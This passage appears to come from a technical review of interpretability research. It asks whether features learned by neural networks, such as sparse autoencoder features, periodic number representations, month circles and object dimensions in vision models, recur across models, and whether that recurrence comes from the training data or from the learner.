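Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the loss having many local optima where training can get stuck, which violates the third condition. The plane violates the fourth because its features remain ambiguous even with perfect training and unlimited data.

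Data from a single run can partly predict whether a feature will recur in other runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how similar each feature's direction is to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features, those more similar to their neighbours, recurred more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because every run would have to find the isolated features. When they compared a stable feature with an unstable one, the stable feature was more crowded about 82% of the time.

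This could have been a geometric accident, since a feature in a crowded region is more likely to resemble some feature in another dictionary. To check, Lim and colleagues rotated the other dictionary at random, which preserved its crowding but destroyed any real correspondence. No feature then had a match above 0.7, and crowding no longer predicted which features had the closest matches. Matched features in the real dictionaries also tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had almost no correlation.

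The number of active features mattered even more than crowding. With $k=64$, 64% of the features were stable across three seeds, and with $k=128$ it was 56%. With $k=256$ it was only 3%. The activation vectors in this model, Pythia 70M, have just 512 numbers, so allowing 256 active features hardly limits the autoencoder at all. In other words, much of the agreement disappears when the grouping rule becomes too weak to choose between solutions. (At this setting most features were also rarely active, but even among those in regular use only about 16% were stable.)

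### Random directions and untrained networks

Another way to test the tool is to limit what it can learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which part of the network kept its random starting weights, or in which each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random one. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions predicted a feature's activity, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts by changing features. Only reconstruction showed a larger gap, at 0.79 against 0.85.

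Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the model's own features. However, the "soft-frozen" version is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be 37 degrees away from it, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover features when the true features are known. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were nearly all among the most common.

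This bias could make models look more alike than they are. If autoencoders mainly find common features, and the text largely determines which features are common, then dictionaries from two models may contain the same common features but miss rarer ones on which the models differ.

Tests on untrained networks show how much the text and the tool can produce when the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, and in many cases the descriptions of the resulting features scored about as well as those for trained models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network with consistent token vectors still preserves information about which token it received, and an autoencoder can turn that information into features that people can name.

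But in the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represent more abstract properties. In the random models, most features stayed specific to one or a few tokens in every layer.

When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with an untrained copy, most of the stable features disappeared, although the descriptions could still score highly. The architecture, text and autoencoder settings were the same, so the stable features must depend on something GPT-2 learned. This is the best evidence in these studies that the tool doesn't create the features by itself, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder divides up what GPT-2 learned in the same way GPT-2 does.

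### One dictionary for four models

According to Lim and colleagues, a 2024 study by Michael Lan and others found that dictionary features form similar spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers. But Ognev and colleagues note that pairing individual features after training matches only a minority of them.

Part of the problem is that separate autoencoders disagree even about a single model. Ognev and colleagues measured this with four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They trained an autoencoder for each and paired every feature with the most highly correlated one in another model's dictionary. The median correlation was about 0.44. When they did the same with two autoencoders for one Qwen model, it was 0.77. Some of the disagreement between models is therefore seed dependence, but changing the model lowers the correlation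 well below what a new seed does. (The figure of 0.77 comes from a single pair of seeds.)

SharedSAE avoids separate dictionaries altogether. Each of the four models has its own encoder and decoder, but all four use the same list of 32,768 features. During training, they process the same text. About half the time they vote together on which 128 features should be active, and the rest of the time a single model, picked at random, chooses for all of them. Each model's features must then rebuild its own activations and those of the other three. Leaving out a small term that revives unused features, the loss is

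$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_m E(x_m,\hat x_m)+\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'}E(x_{m'},\hat x_{m\to m'})$$

where $N$ is the number of models, $E$ is the reconstruction error relative to the size of the vector, and $\hat x_{m\to m'}$ is the attempt to rebuild model $m'$ from the features of model $m$.

The median correlation between models rose to 0.79, even when each model's features were selected independently. On an average token, all four models had 59 of the 128 features in common, compared with about 3 by chance. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate autoencoders did.

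These figures are harder to interpret than the 0.44, because the training rewards agreement between models. The second term of the loss improves when feature 500 means the same thing in every model. In an earlier version of the experiment, dropping that term lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70, and even then a vote across the models selected a common set of features. The design also discourages features that only one model uses, since any such feature takes one of the 128 places from the others. Ognev and colleagues found only 24 features that a single model used exclusively, but the low count may be due as much to the competition for places as to the models.

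Joint training can't produce agreement from nothing, though, because the researchers tested the dictionary on text that wasn't used to train it. They also froze a dictionary trained on three models and added the fourth by training only a new encoder and decoder. On average, the added model's reconstructions kept 97.9% of the variance that its own autoencoder explained, and its features correlated with those of the others at 0.785, the same as in joint training. A Qwen3.5 model that replaces ordinary attention with a different mechanism in three of every four blocks did almost as well, with 97.2%. The added model had no influence on the frozen features, so they must suit models they didn't come from. However, training still pushed the added model towards the features learned from the original models.

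The examples in the paper are not typical features, because Ognev and colleagues selected them for matching across all four models. To find meaningful features, they started from 13 families of concepts reported in earlier work and kept a feature only if it responded to the concept in every model. Most candidates failed, and the paper shows six that passed. For the examples of rare features, they required the 15 text positions that activated the feature most strongly to be identical in all four models. These examples show that closely matching features exist, but not how common they are.

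### An interface for compatible models

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) translated each model's activations into a common space, then trained a single autoencoder on that space. They first screened nine candidate models against a Llama model. For each candidate, they fitted a linear map from its activations to Llama's and tested whether the mapped activations could identify the matching text among 4,096 possibilities. The test succeeded at least 98% of the time for four models and less than 5% of the time for the other five, which they excluded.

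They trained the common space on Llama and three of the successful models, and attached the fourth, OLMo, later. Any two models then had similar sets of active features on the same text. The number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.59 and 0.61, compared with around 0.001 by chance. Each model had 32 active features, so about 24 were shared.

That is the wrong level for comparison, however, because training had already moved the models' vectors for the same text close together, and an autoencoder that receives nearly the same vector twice will activate many of the same features. The overlap mainly shows that the translation worked. OLMo's result is somewhat better evidence, because neither the autoencoder nor the shared part of the translation was trained on OLMo, and its overlap with the other models was just as high. But OLMo's adapter was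 also trained to map each text close to the other models' vectors for that text.

Kim and colleagues screened out incompatible models, which was reasonable because they wanted a practical interface and said it was for compatible ones. But their result would be biased as a measure of how often features recur, because the incompatible models were never compared. Failing the test also doesn't prove that a model has different features. Gemma-3-4B failed it, yet a smaller Gemma 3 model shared a dictionary with Llama and Qwen in Ognev and colleagues' experiment.

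Kim and colleagues illustrate the shared dictionary with a feature for cardinal numbers and one for nationalities. The texts that most activated these features overlapped between models by 0.85 and 0.82, while the median overlap among the 590 features they considered was 0.57, and nine out of ten scored below 0.78. They chose both examples from the high-overlap group before looking at the texts, so they could not pick the most appealing descriptions, but the examples are still unusually favourable.

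### Separating the model from the tool

Using a different type of autoencoder on each model would be a stricter test than using a new seed. If a feature still recurred, the bias of a single autoencoder design could not explain it.

The most useful comparison for a dictionary shared by several models is a dictionary trained in the same way on untrained copies of those models. Several of Ognev and colleagues' rare examples detect single words, such as "free" and "United". Heap and colleagues found that random networks yield features of this kind, so agreement on them could come from the text alone. Ognev and colleagues also report a feature that responds to evaluations in two languages, which is much harder to explain that way because the words differ.

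Researchers can also look for agreement that doesn't depend on which features the autoencoder selects. When Ognev and colleagues compared the decoder directions of the features all four models used, the similarity was 0.34, against 0.17 when they paired features at random. This is evidence of shared structure, but weaker than one would expect from the correlation of 0.79.

Finally, researchers can change a feature and see how the model's output changes. If two models fully share a feature, changing it should affect both in the same way. Ognev and colleagues scored how strongly each feature influenced a model's output, and the scores correlated at only 0.48 between models. Scores for how well a description fitted the text that activated a feature correlated at about 0.9. The models are apparently more alike in when a feature is active than in how it affects their output.

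## Number features: varying the data and the learner separately

Language models represent whole numbers with a repeating pattern, which researchers can find directly in the models' vectors without training a sparse autoencoder. The same pattern appears in many kinds of model, so it is a good case for testing the two explanations. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, changed the training text while keeping the network the same, then did the reverse. The pattern remained after every change, but whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its vector depended on both the text and the network.

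### A repeating pattern in number vectors

A language model starts by looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The Llama 3 tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for Llama 3 models, treats every whole number from 0 to 999 as one token, so a model that uses it learns 1,000 number embeddings. If every tenth embedding has something in common, the list has a pattern with a period of 10. A Fourier transform detects such patterns by comparing the list with waves of different lengths:

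$$P(\nu)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\lVert\sum_{n}e(n)\cos(2\pi\nu n)\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert\sum_{n}e(n)\sin(2\pi\nu n)\Big\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $e(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$, $N$ is how many numbers there are, and $\nu$ is the frequency of the wave, which is 1/10 for a period of 10. The double bars mean the length of a vector, and $P(\nu)$ is the power at frequency $\nu$. A frequency with much more power than its neighbours appears as a spike in the spectrum.

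In a small example, each number from 0 to 19 has a single value instead of a vector. The value is 5 for 0 and 10, and 1 for all the others. At a frequency of 1/10, the two large values fall at the same point of the wave and reinforce each other, so the power is 3.2. At 1/20, they fall at opposite points and cancel out. The power is also 3.2 at 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10, because those waves also repeat a whole number of times in ten steps. Marking the multiples of ten is therefore enough to produce spikes at periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2.

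*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of language models. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that all eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies. However, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that OLMo 2 32B departs from the pattern. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that a close match could be evidence that architecture and optimization produce the pattern, but they did not test this by varying architecture and data separately.

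### Round numbers in ordinary text

The same spikes appear in the data without a model. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in their training text, applied the Fourier transform to the counts, and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

This is probably because people prefer round numbers. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) found 14,819 uses of 100 in about 100 million words of British English, but only 881 of 99 and 429 of 101. People round when they don't know the exact figure or don't need it. An older study, *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, found that powers of ten appear on far more web pages than other numbers do.

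This regularity is partly a human convention, because 100 is round only for people who count in tens. Comrie, in *Numeral Bases*, classifies 125 of 196 languages as decimal. Another 20 count in twenties, and 22 count in twenties up to 99 and then switch to hundreds. Ekari, a language of Indonesian Papua, counts in sixties. Base ten has also spread by copying. Many languages of Mexico and Central America used to count in twenties but adopted the Spanish word for 100, and decimal hundreds along with it. Woodin and colleagues mention the theory that decimal systems began with counting on ten fingers. If that's right, the spikes that language models learned from text go back to human anatomy and contact between cultures.

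### A spike is not a readable last digit

To find out whether the embeddings also reveal the last digit, Fu and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each entry of the embedding by a weight, adds up the results for each possible digit and chooses the digit with the highest total. They trained it on some of the numbers and tested it on the rest. They reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects the accuracy for guessing. With $T$ equally common classes,

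$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

so 0 means chance and 100% means a perfect score. For the last digit, $T$ is 10, and a kappa of 85.4% corresponds to about 87% correct answers.

They also proved a theorem about how the spike relates to the probe. Sort the numbers into ten classes by last digit and average the embeddings in each class. The total power at period 10 and its fractions, $\Phi_{10}$, measures how far apart these averages are:

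$$\frac{\Phi_{10}}{N}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=0}^{9}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the average for last digit $r$, and $\mu$ is the average for all numbers. If the power is zero, all ten averages coincide, and Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can beat chance. This holds for logistic regression, the kind of probe they trained, but is slightly too strong for linear rules in general. Suppose three even numbers have the values −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, yet the rule "negative means even" is right four times out of six. Still, no linear rule can perfectly separate classes whose averages coincide, so perfect separation requires power at these frequencies.

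A linear probe may fail to separate classes that have distinct averages, because the members of each class can be scattered widely. For example, suppose the numbers 0 to 999 are placed along a line, each at twice its last digit plus 0.001 for every ten it contains. Numbers ending in 3 then lie between 6 and 6.1, those ending in 4 lie between 8 and 8.1, and nine cuts divide the line into ten groups, one for each last digit. If every ten adds 10 instead of 0.001, numbers ending in 3 stretch from 6 to 996 and are mixed in with all the others. A linear probe can still make only nine cuts, so it does barely better than guessing.

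The total power at period 10 and its fractions is exactly the same in both arrangements, because the distances between the class averages don't change. Even in the second arrangement, these frequencies have about four times as much power as their neighbours, which produces a visible spike. Fu and colleagues used arrangements of this kind in their proof.

With real embeddings, which have many dimensions, what matters is whether the averages differ in a direction where the classes are narrow. Fisher's discriminant measures this by finding the direction $v$ with the highest ratio of spread between classes to spread within them:

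$$\max_v\ \frac{v^\top S_B\,v}{v^\top S_W\,v}$$

$S_B$ describes how the class averages differ, and $S_W$ describes how the members of each class differ from that class's average. The Fourier spectrum sums power across all dimensions, so it can't show whether the periodic signal lies in a direction where the classes are narrow or wide. For example, Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. It had more power at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but its discriminant ratio was about a hundred times smaller, and the probe could not read the last digit.

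A linear probe can also miss information that the network has. In the transformer, kappa was 85.4% for the last digit but only 63.5% for the remainder after division by 5, even though the last digit determines that remainder. This is probably because numbers with remainder 3, for example, end in either 3 or 8, and if these form two separate clusters, a linear rule may be unable to group them without including other numbers. Kappa here measures only how easily a simple readout can recover a property.

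### Changing the text

For the data experiments, Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They kept the network and optimizer the same and disrupted the text in different ways:

| What the network could learn from | Kappa for the last digit (%) |
|---|---|
| Original text, up to 1,024 tokens at a time | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in view at once | 77.2 |
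| 64 tokens at a time | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers in view at once | 53.0 |
| Eight tokens at a time | 51.7 |
| Four tokens at a time | 47.4 |
| One number in view at once | 45.0 |
| Two tokens at a time | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies preserved | About 0 |

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained in every case, including the last, where each number was an independent random draw. Neither the surrounding words nor the other numbers contained any information about it, so the only regularity left was how common each number was overall. That is enough to produce the spikes but not to make the last digit readable.

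The other rows show where the information about last digits comes from. In the swapping experiment, the researchers replaced the run of numbers in each text with a run from elsewhere in the collection. This kept realistic sequences of numbers but broke their connection to the words around them, and the score fell to 28.8%. When the network had the words but only one number at a time, it scored 45.0%. Both sources help, but neither is enough alone. For example, a number after "nearly" is more likely to be round, and two numbers in the same text may be neighbours in a list.

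In some of these experiments, Fu and colleagues kept the text the same but limited how many numbers the network could use at once by restricting which earlier tokens it could draw on. This is in some sense a change to the network, but its effect is much like training on shorter documents, so it is reasonable to count it as a change of data. The experiments with swapped and random numbers are clearer cases because they changed the text itself.

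All of the experiments preserved how often each number occurs, so round numbers remained unusually common in the text. The experiments show that frequency is sufficient for the spikes, but not that the spikes would disappear if round numbers were no longer unusually common. A direct test would be to make all numbers equally common in the text, or make their frequency decline smoothly with size, and then look for spikes.

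### Changing the network

In the other set of experiments, Fu and colleagues kept the original text and changed the architecture and optimizer. Besides the transformer and the LSTM, they trained two linear recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which also carry a memory forward but update it by a simpler rule. They used two optimizers, AdamW and the newer Muon. The table gives kappa for the last digit as a percentage:

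| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | Near 0 |

All of these networks had the spikes. The choice of optimizer changed the readability of the last digit by up to 13 points, but neither optimizer was better for every architecture.

The LSTM is the most informative case because it received the same text as the others but didn't develop the feature. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts, so it seems to have learned little about numbers beyond how common they are. It had 232 million parameters, against about 320 million for the transformer. Fu and colleagues argue that size is not the cause, because an LSTM with four layers instead of 12 failed in the same way. But that result doesn't rule out that a larger LSTM would develop the feature.

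Their attempt to repair the LSTM provides a better argument. They added residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can bypass the layer. This required no extra weights and raised kappa from chance to 39% for the last digit and 85% for telling odd numbers from even ones. Transformers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 all have residual connections, so this may be one of the shared biases that make the feature recur. But it can't be the only one, since the repaired LSTM still scored well below the others. Alternatively, the plain LSTM may have been a weak learner. Deep networks without residual connections are often hard to train, and a badly trained network will lack many features, whatever its biases.

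The researchers also tried two older methods that represent words by how often they appear near other words. On the same text, word2vec scored 29.3% and a method based on pointwise mutual information (PMI) scored 27.1%, compared with 45.0% for the transformer when it had access to only one number at a time. Simple word statistics can therefore recover part of the feature without a deep network, but the transformer recovers more of it.

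By the criteria for the two explanations, the spike comes from the data. It survived every change of network and optimizer, and it exists in the counts before any network is trained. The readable last digit needs both explanations, because it disappears if the text lacks the right information or if the network is unsuitable. A researcher who looked only at the spectrum would therefore wrongly attribute both properties of the embeddings to the data alone.

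The data experiments all used the transformer with Muon, and the network experiments all used the original text, so they don't show whether Mamba-2 relies on the same clues as the transformer. The networks were also small by current standards, although the last digit is also readable in larger ones. Fu and colleagues found kappas of at least 99% for the last digit in eight publicly available models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. For remainders after division by 7 or 9, seven of the eight models were at or near chance, but the largest, DeepSeek-V3, scored 84.4% for 7 and 92.0% for 9. A preference for round numbers wouldn't produce those features, so larger models probably learn more about numbers than these experiments can explain.

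### Networks trained only on addition

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch only on addition problems. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer split them into groups of three. In the other, every number was below 1,000 and was a single token.

With the long numbers, both optimizers produced sharp spikes and nearly perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The network has to work out each group of three digits in the answer from the matching groups in the question:

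$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the 1 or 0 carried from the group to the right. For example, 700 + 600 gives 300 in that group and a carry of 1. The network therefore has to calculate remainders after division by 1,000, which determine the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

With the short numbers, nothing wraps around. Scores stayed near chance, and the spectra varied with the optimizer and random start. With AdamW, only one of the two runs learned to solve new problems.

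These short problems partly supply the test that the language experiments lacked. They consisted of every pair of numbers whose sum was below 1,000, so each number $n$ appeared in $2{,}001-n$ places. That count declines smoothly as $n$ grows, so round numbers weren't overrepresented, and the consistent spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 were absent. This fits the idea that round numbers cause the spikes in language models, but the task was different too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

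Another experiment trained networks on the same kind of six-digit additions with two different tokenizers. The network developed the feature when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers had their own token. An engineer chooses the tokenizer, but it changes what the network receives, so this counts as a difference in data. Fu and colleagues attribute the feature's absence in the second case to the lack of remainders to calculate. It might also matter that there are hundreds of thousands of six-digit numbers, so each one's token appears far less often than a three-digit token.

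The last of these experiments changed the number system. Networks trained on base-10 addition developed perfectly readable remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while those trained on base 15 developed them for 3, 5 and 15. This is strong evidence for the data explanation, since the features followed the convention the researchers chose.

Base 16 produced neither consistent spikes nor readable remainders. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes a remainder after division by 10 equivalent to a pair of remainders after division by 2 and by 5. The digit 7, for instance, corresponds to the pair (1, 2). Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 has no such split because its only prime factor is 2. This can't be the full explanation, and it is still unclear why base 16 fails. Earlier researchers trained networks to add with remainders after division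 by 113, which is prime and doesn't split either, and those networks did develop periodic features.

### Why months form a circle

Numbers are only one kind of concept, and nobody has repeated the full set of experiments on another. But there is a mathematical account of how similar patterns arise for months and years. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. Their derivation for months goes as follows:

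1. Word embedding models such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products approximate the PMI of each pair of words, much as in Huh and colleagues' derivation.

2. For two months, PMI depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. January and March have about the same value as June and August. If $t_i$ is the position of month $i$ in the year, then

$$\text{PMI}(i,j)=K(t_i-t_j)$$

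3. In a table of these values, each row is the row above shifted by one place. The main patterns in any table of this kind are sine and cosine waves.

4. The vector for month $m$ therefore has the coordinates

$$\left(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\ \ldots\right)$$

The first two coordinates trace a circle. The later ones are faster waves with smaller amplitudes, which add ripples to the circle. For a simpler example, suppose each of the four seasons has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite one. Placing them at the four points of a compass, one unit from the centre, gives these dot products. Years don't wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open curve instead of a circle.

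The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal vectors of large language models. However, the proof covers only the word embedding models, and large language models also adjust their vectors to the context. For example, "May" is ambiguous, and the months form a more circular arrangement in later layers if the prompt makes clear that it means the month.

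Karkada and colleagues then tried to remove the cause by deleting every entry in the table of word statistics that paired two months and recomputing the embeddings. The months (they left out "May") still formed a circle in the right order. The regularity remained in the data because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are seasonal, and a month's links to those words are enough to determine its place in the year.

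Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the derivation to other kinds of symmetry. For example, large language models arrange celestial objects on a sphere, and in the extended theory this arrangement follows from symmetry in how the objects' names occur together in text.

These derivations assume a particular kind of learner, so they don't show that the data alone determine the shape. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. They kept the correlations the same and varied the size of the compressed vector. When it had fewer than six entries, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12, each feature had its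 own direction.

In larger autoencoders trained on Wikipedia text, related words formed clusters when the network had to compress heavily. The clusters weakened when the network had more capacity, but reappeared when training also penalized large weights. As with the last digit, the data contain a regularity, and the network's capacity and training help determine whether it appears in the features.

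### Whether models use the pattern

A probe shows that researchers can read a property from a network, but not that the network uses it. Fu and colleagues offer some evidence of use. They trained two of their transformers further on addition, and the one first trained on the original text learned faster than the one first trained on random numbers. But the second network had never seen a number in a meaningful context, so it may have learned more slowly for reasons other than its lack of readable last digits.

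Direct interventions provide better evidence. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a straight line with repeating circles, and add two numbers by manipulating it. When they altered the helix, the models' answers changed.

Models also use these number features when the question isn't about numbers. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it arranges the months in a circle and could in principle find the answer by moving six steps around it. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered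 with the sum, such as 14, or with the sum plus 100, and never with a month. The features that carry the sum have periods of 2, 5 and 10, and the researchers could change the model's answers about months by altering them.

The circle of months appeared in the model's vectors for the input month, but not where the model did the addition. The model did the sums for months, weekdays and hours using a feature whose period comes from base-ten writing. Two models could therefore share the circle and still calculate dates differently.

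## Object features across 162 vision models

Fu and colleagues trained the networks themselves and changed one thing at a time, so they could separate the influence of the text from that of the network. But much of the evidence about features of objects, such as food or animals, comes from networks that other people had already trained, and these often differ in several ways at once. Mahner and colleagues compared 162 such networks and suggested that the features these networks share reflect the visual world itself.

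### Turning similarities into dimensions

The networks include 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, nine MLP-Mixers (a design built from plain layers) and three hybrids. More than half of them learned from some version of ImageNet. The researchers gave every network the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the layer before the output. The analysis then had five steps:

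1. They calculated how similar each network's vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ were for every pair of photographs:

$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

   Identical vectors have a similarity of 1 and distant ones a similarity near 0. The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

2. They searched for a table $W$ with one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers, such that $S\approx WW^\top$. In other words, the dot product of two rows should give the similarity of those two photographs. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to it.

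3. They paired the dimensions of two networks one-to-one so that the total match was as high as possible. The match between two columns is their squared cosine:

$$s=\frac{(w\cdot w')^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert w'\rVert^2}$$

4. Columns without negative numbers overlap somewhat by chance. The researchers therefore shuffled the photographs 1,000 times to find a chance threshold, and rescaled each real match with the same formula that Gröger and colleagues used.

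5. They averaged a dimension's rescaled matches over the other 161 networks. This average is its universality score.

A toy case with three networks, four photographs and two dimensions per network shows how the score works:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Black dog | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Brown car | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
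| Black car | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Networks A and B sort the photographs into dogs and cars, while network C sorts them by colour. A's dog dimension matches B's with a perfect score of 1. A's dog dimension and C's brown dimension each contain two photographs and share one, so their cosine is 0.5 and their match score is 0.25. If the chance threshold were 0.2, the 0.25 would shrink to 0.05/0.8, or 0.06, and the dog dimension's universality would be the average of 1 and 0.06, or 0.53. A dimension that matched both other networks moderately well could get the same universality score.

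Like other extraction tools, this one favours certain kinds of feature, and Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that it can't recover features stored in superposition.

### Which dimensions recur

The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores from almost 0 to 0.54, with an average of about 0.20. To estimate the highest realistic score, the researchers repeated the decomposition of each network from different random starts. The median agreement between repeats was 0.84. The most universal dimension reached only 64% of this ceiling, though retraining the networks as well would probably lower the ceiling. A score of 0.54 could mean a moderate match in every network or a close match in about half of them.

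The scores don't depend much on which photographs are used. The networks ranked similarly in average universality on images of objects in cluttered scenes, seen from unusual angles, with a correlation of 0.81.

To learn what the dimensions represent, the researchers chose 1,059 of them and showed online raters the 64 photographs that scored highest on each. Raters decided whether the photographs shared an object or concept, a visual property such as colour, both, or neither. The raters found no clear common property in 78% of the dimensions with low universality, but in only 4% of those with high universality. About the high-universality dimensions, they judged that 80% at least partly represented a concept. For example, a dimension for prepared food had a universality of 0.30, one for round objects such as dials and wheels had 0.15, and one that mixed animals, tools and people had 0.01.

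Individual raters agreed with the majority only about two-thirds of the time, but a check without raters gave the same result. The researchers tried to predict each dimension from a language model's vectors for the objects' names. Dimensions that were easier to predict this way tended to be more universal, with a correlation of 0.62. How well simple image statistics, such as brightness and edges, predicted a dimension had no correlation with its universality.

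The networks also agree on simpler visual properties, and this agreement seems to be at least as strong as their agreement on objects. When the researchers repeated the analysis near the input, raters called only 3% of the dimensions purely conceptual, and average universality was 0.38, almost twice as high as in the layer before the output. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers scored each depth only against the same depth in other networks.

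Universal dimensions also weren't more important to the networks that had them. Removing one damaged the reconstruction of a network's similarities about as much as removing a dimension few other networks shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features did matter more in GPT-2, but they compared repeated runs of an autoencoder on one network.

### Networks with random weights

Mahner and colleagues also tested untrained versions of all 79 architectures in the collection. The untrained networks' dimensions had an average universality of 0.047 when measured against the trained networks, slightly above the 0.030 for pure noise. Dimensions taken directly from the pixels scored 0.031. So the dimensions that trained networks share come mostly from learning, and neither the photographs nor the architectures can produce them alone.

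When the researchers scored the untrained networks against each other, however, the average was 0.223, slightly higher than for the trained networks. Like the untrained language models with high CKA, these networks agree without having learned anything. Trained networks agree on different dimensions from untrained ones, and this difference is the evidence of learning.

### Architecture, objective and data

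To look for the cause, Mahner and colleagues averaged each network's 50 scores and compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one factor. In the table, $\omega^2$ estimates the share of the variation between networks that the factor explains, and $g$ is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons.

| What differed | Networks | Result | Effect size |
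|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, among ImageNet classifiers | 64 | Not significant (p = 0.33) | $\omega^2$ = 0.07 |
| Visual task, with the same architecture and images | 23 | Significant (p < 0.001) | $\omega^2$ = 0.60 |
| Contrastive or other objectives without labels | 10 | Not significant (p = 0.065) | $g$ = 1.76 |
| Learning from images, captions or both | 9 | Not significant (p = 0.43) | $\omega^2$ = 0.38 |
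| Smaller or larger version of ImageNet | 12 | Not significant (p > 0.99) | $g$ = −0.18 |
| Source of captioned web images | 7 | Less variation than in random groups of seven (p = 0.009) | – |
| Subject of the images: faces, scenes or objects | 4 | Averages from 0.056 to 0.106 | – |

The architecture result is the most reliable of the non-significant ones because it involves the most networks. But the 95% interval for its effect runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so architecture could still explain more than a quarter of the variation.

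The other non-significant results are much weaker evidence. The difference of 1.76 standard deviations is very large and missed significance only because of the correction. The reported figures imply that the correction multiplied each p-value by five, so the uncorrected value would have been about 0.013. An effect that explains 38% of the variation would be important if it were real, but nine networks are too few to tell. The estimated difference between the two ImageNets is close to zero, but the comparison doesn't rule out a large difference in either direction. With six networks in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from −1.3 to 1.0 standard deviations.

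The training objective did make a clear difference among networks trained on Taskonomy, a collection of photographs of building interiors labeled for about two dozen visual tasks. Dimensions were most universal in networks that learned to classify objects or scenes, and least universal in those that learned two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise. No single factor accounts for universality in all these comparisons, as Mahner and colleagues say, but several could each account for part of it.

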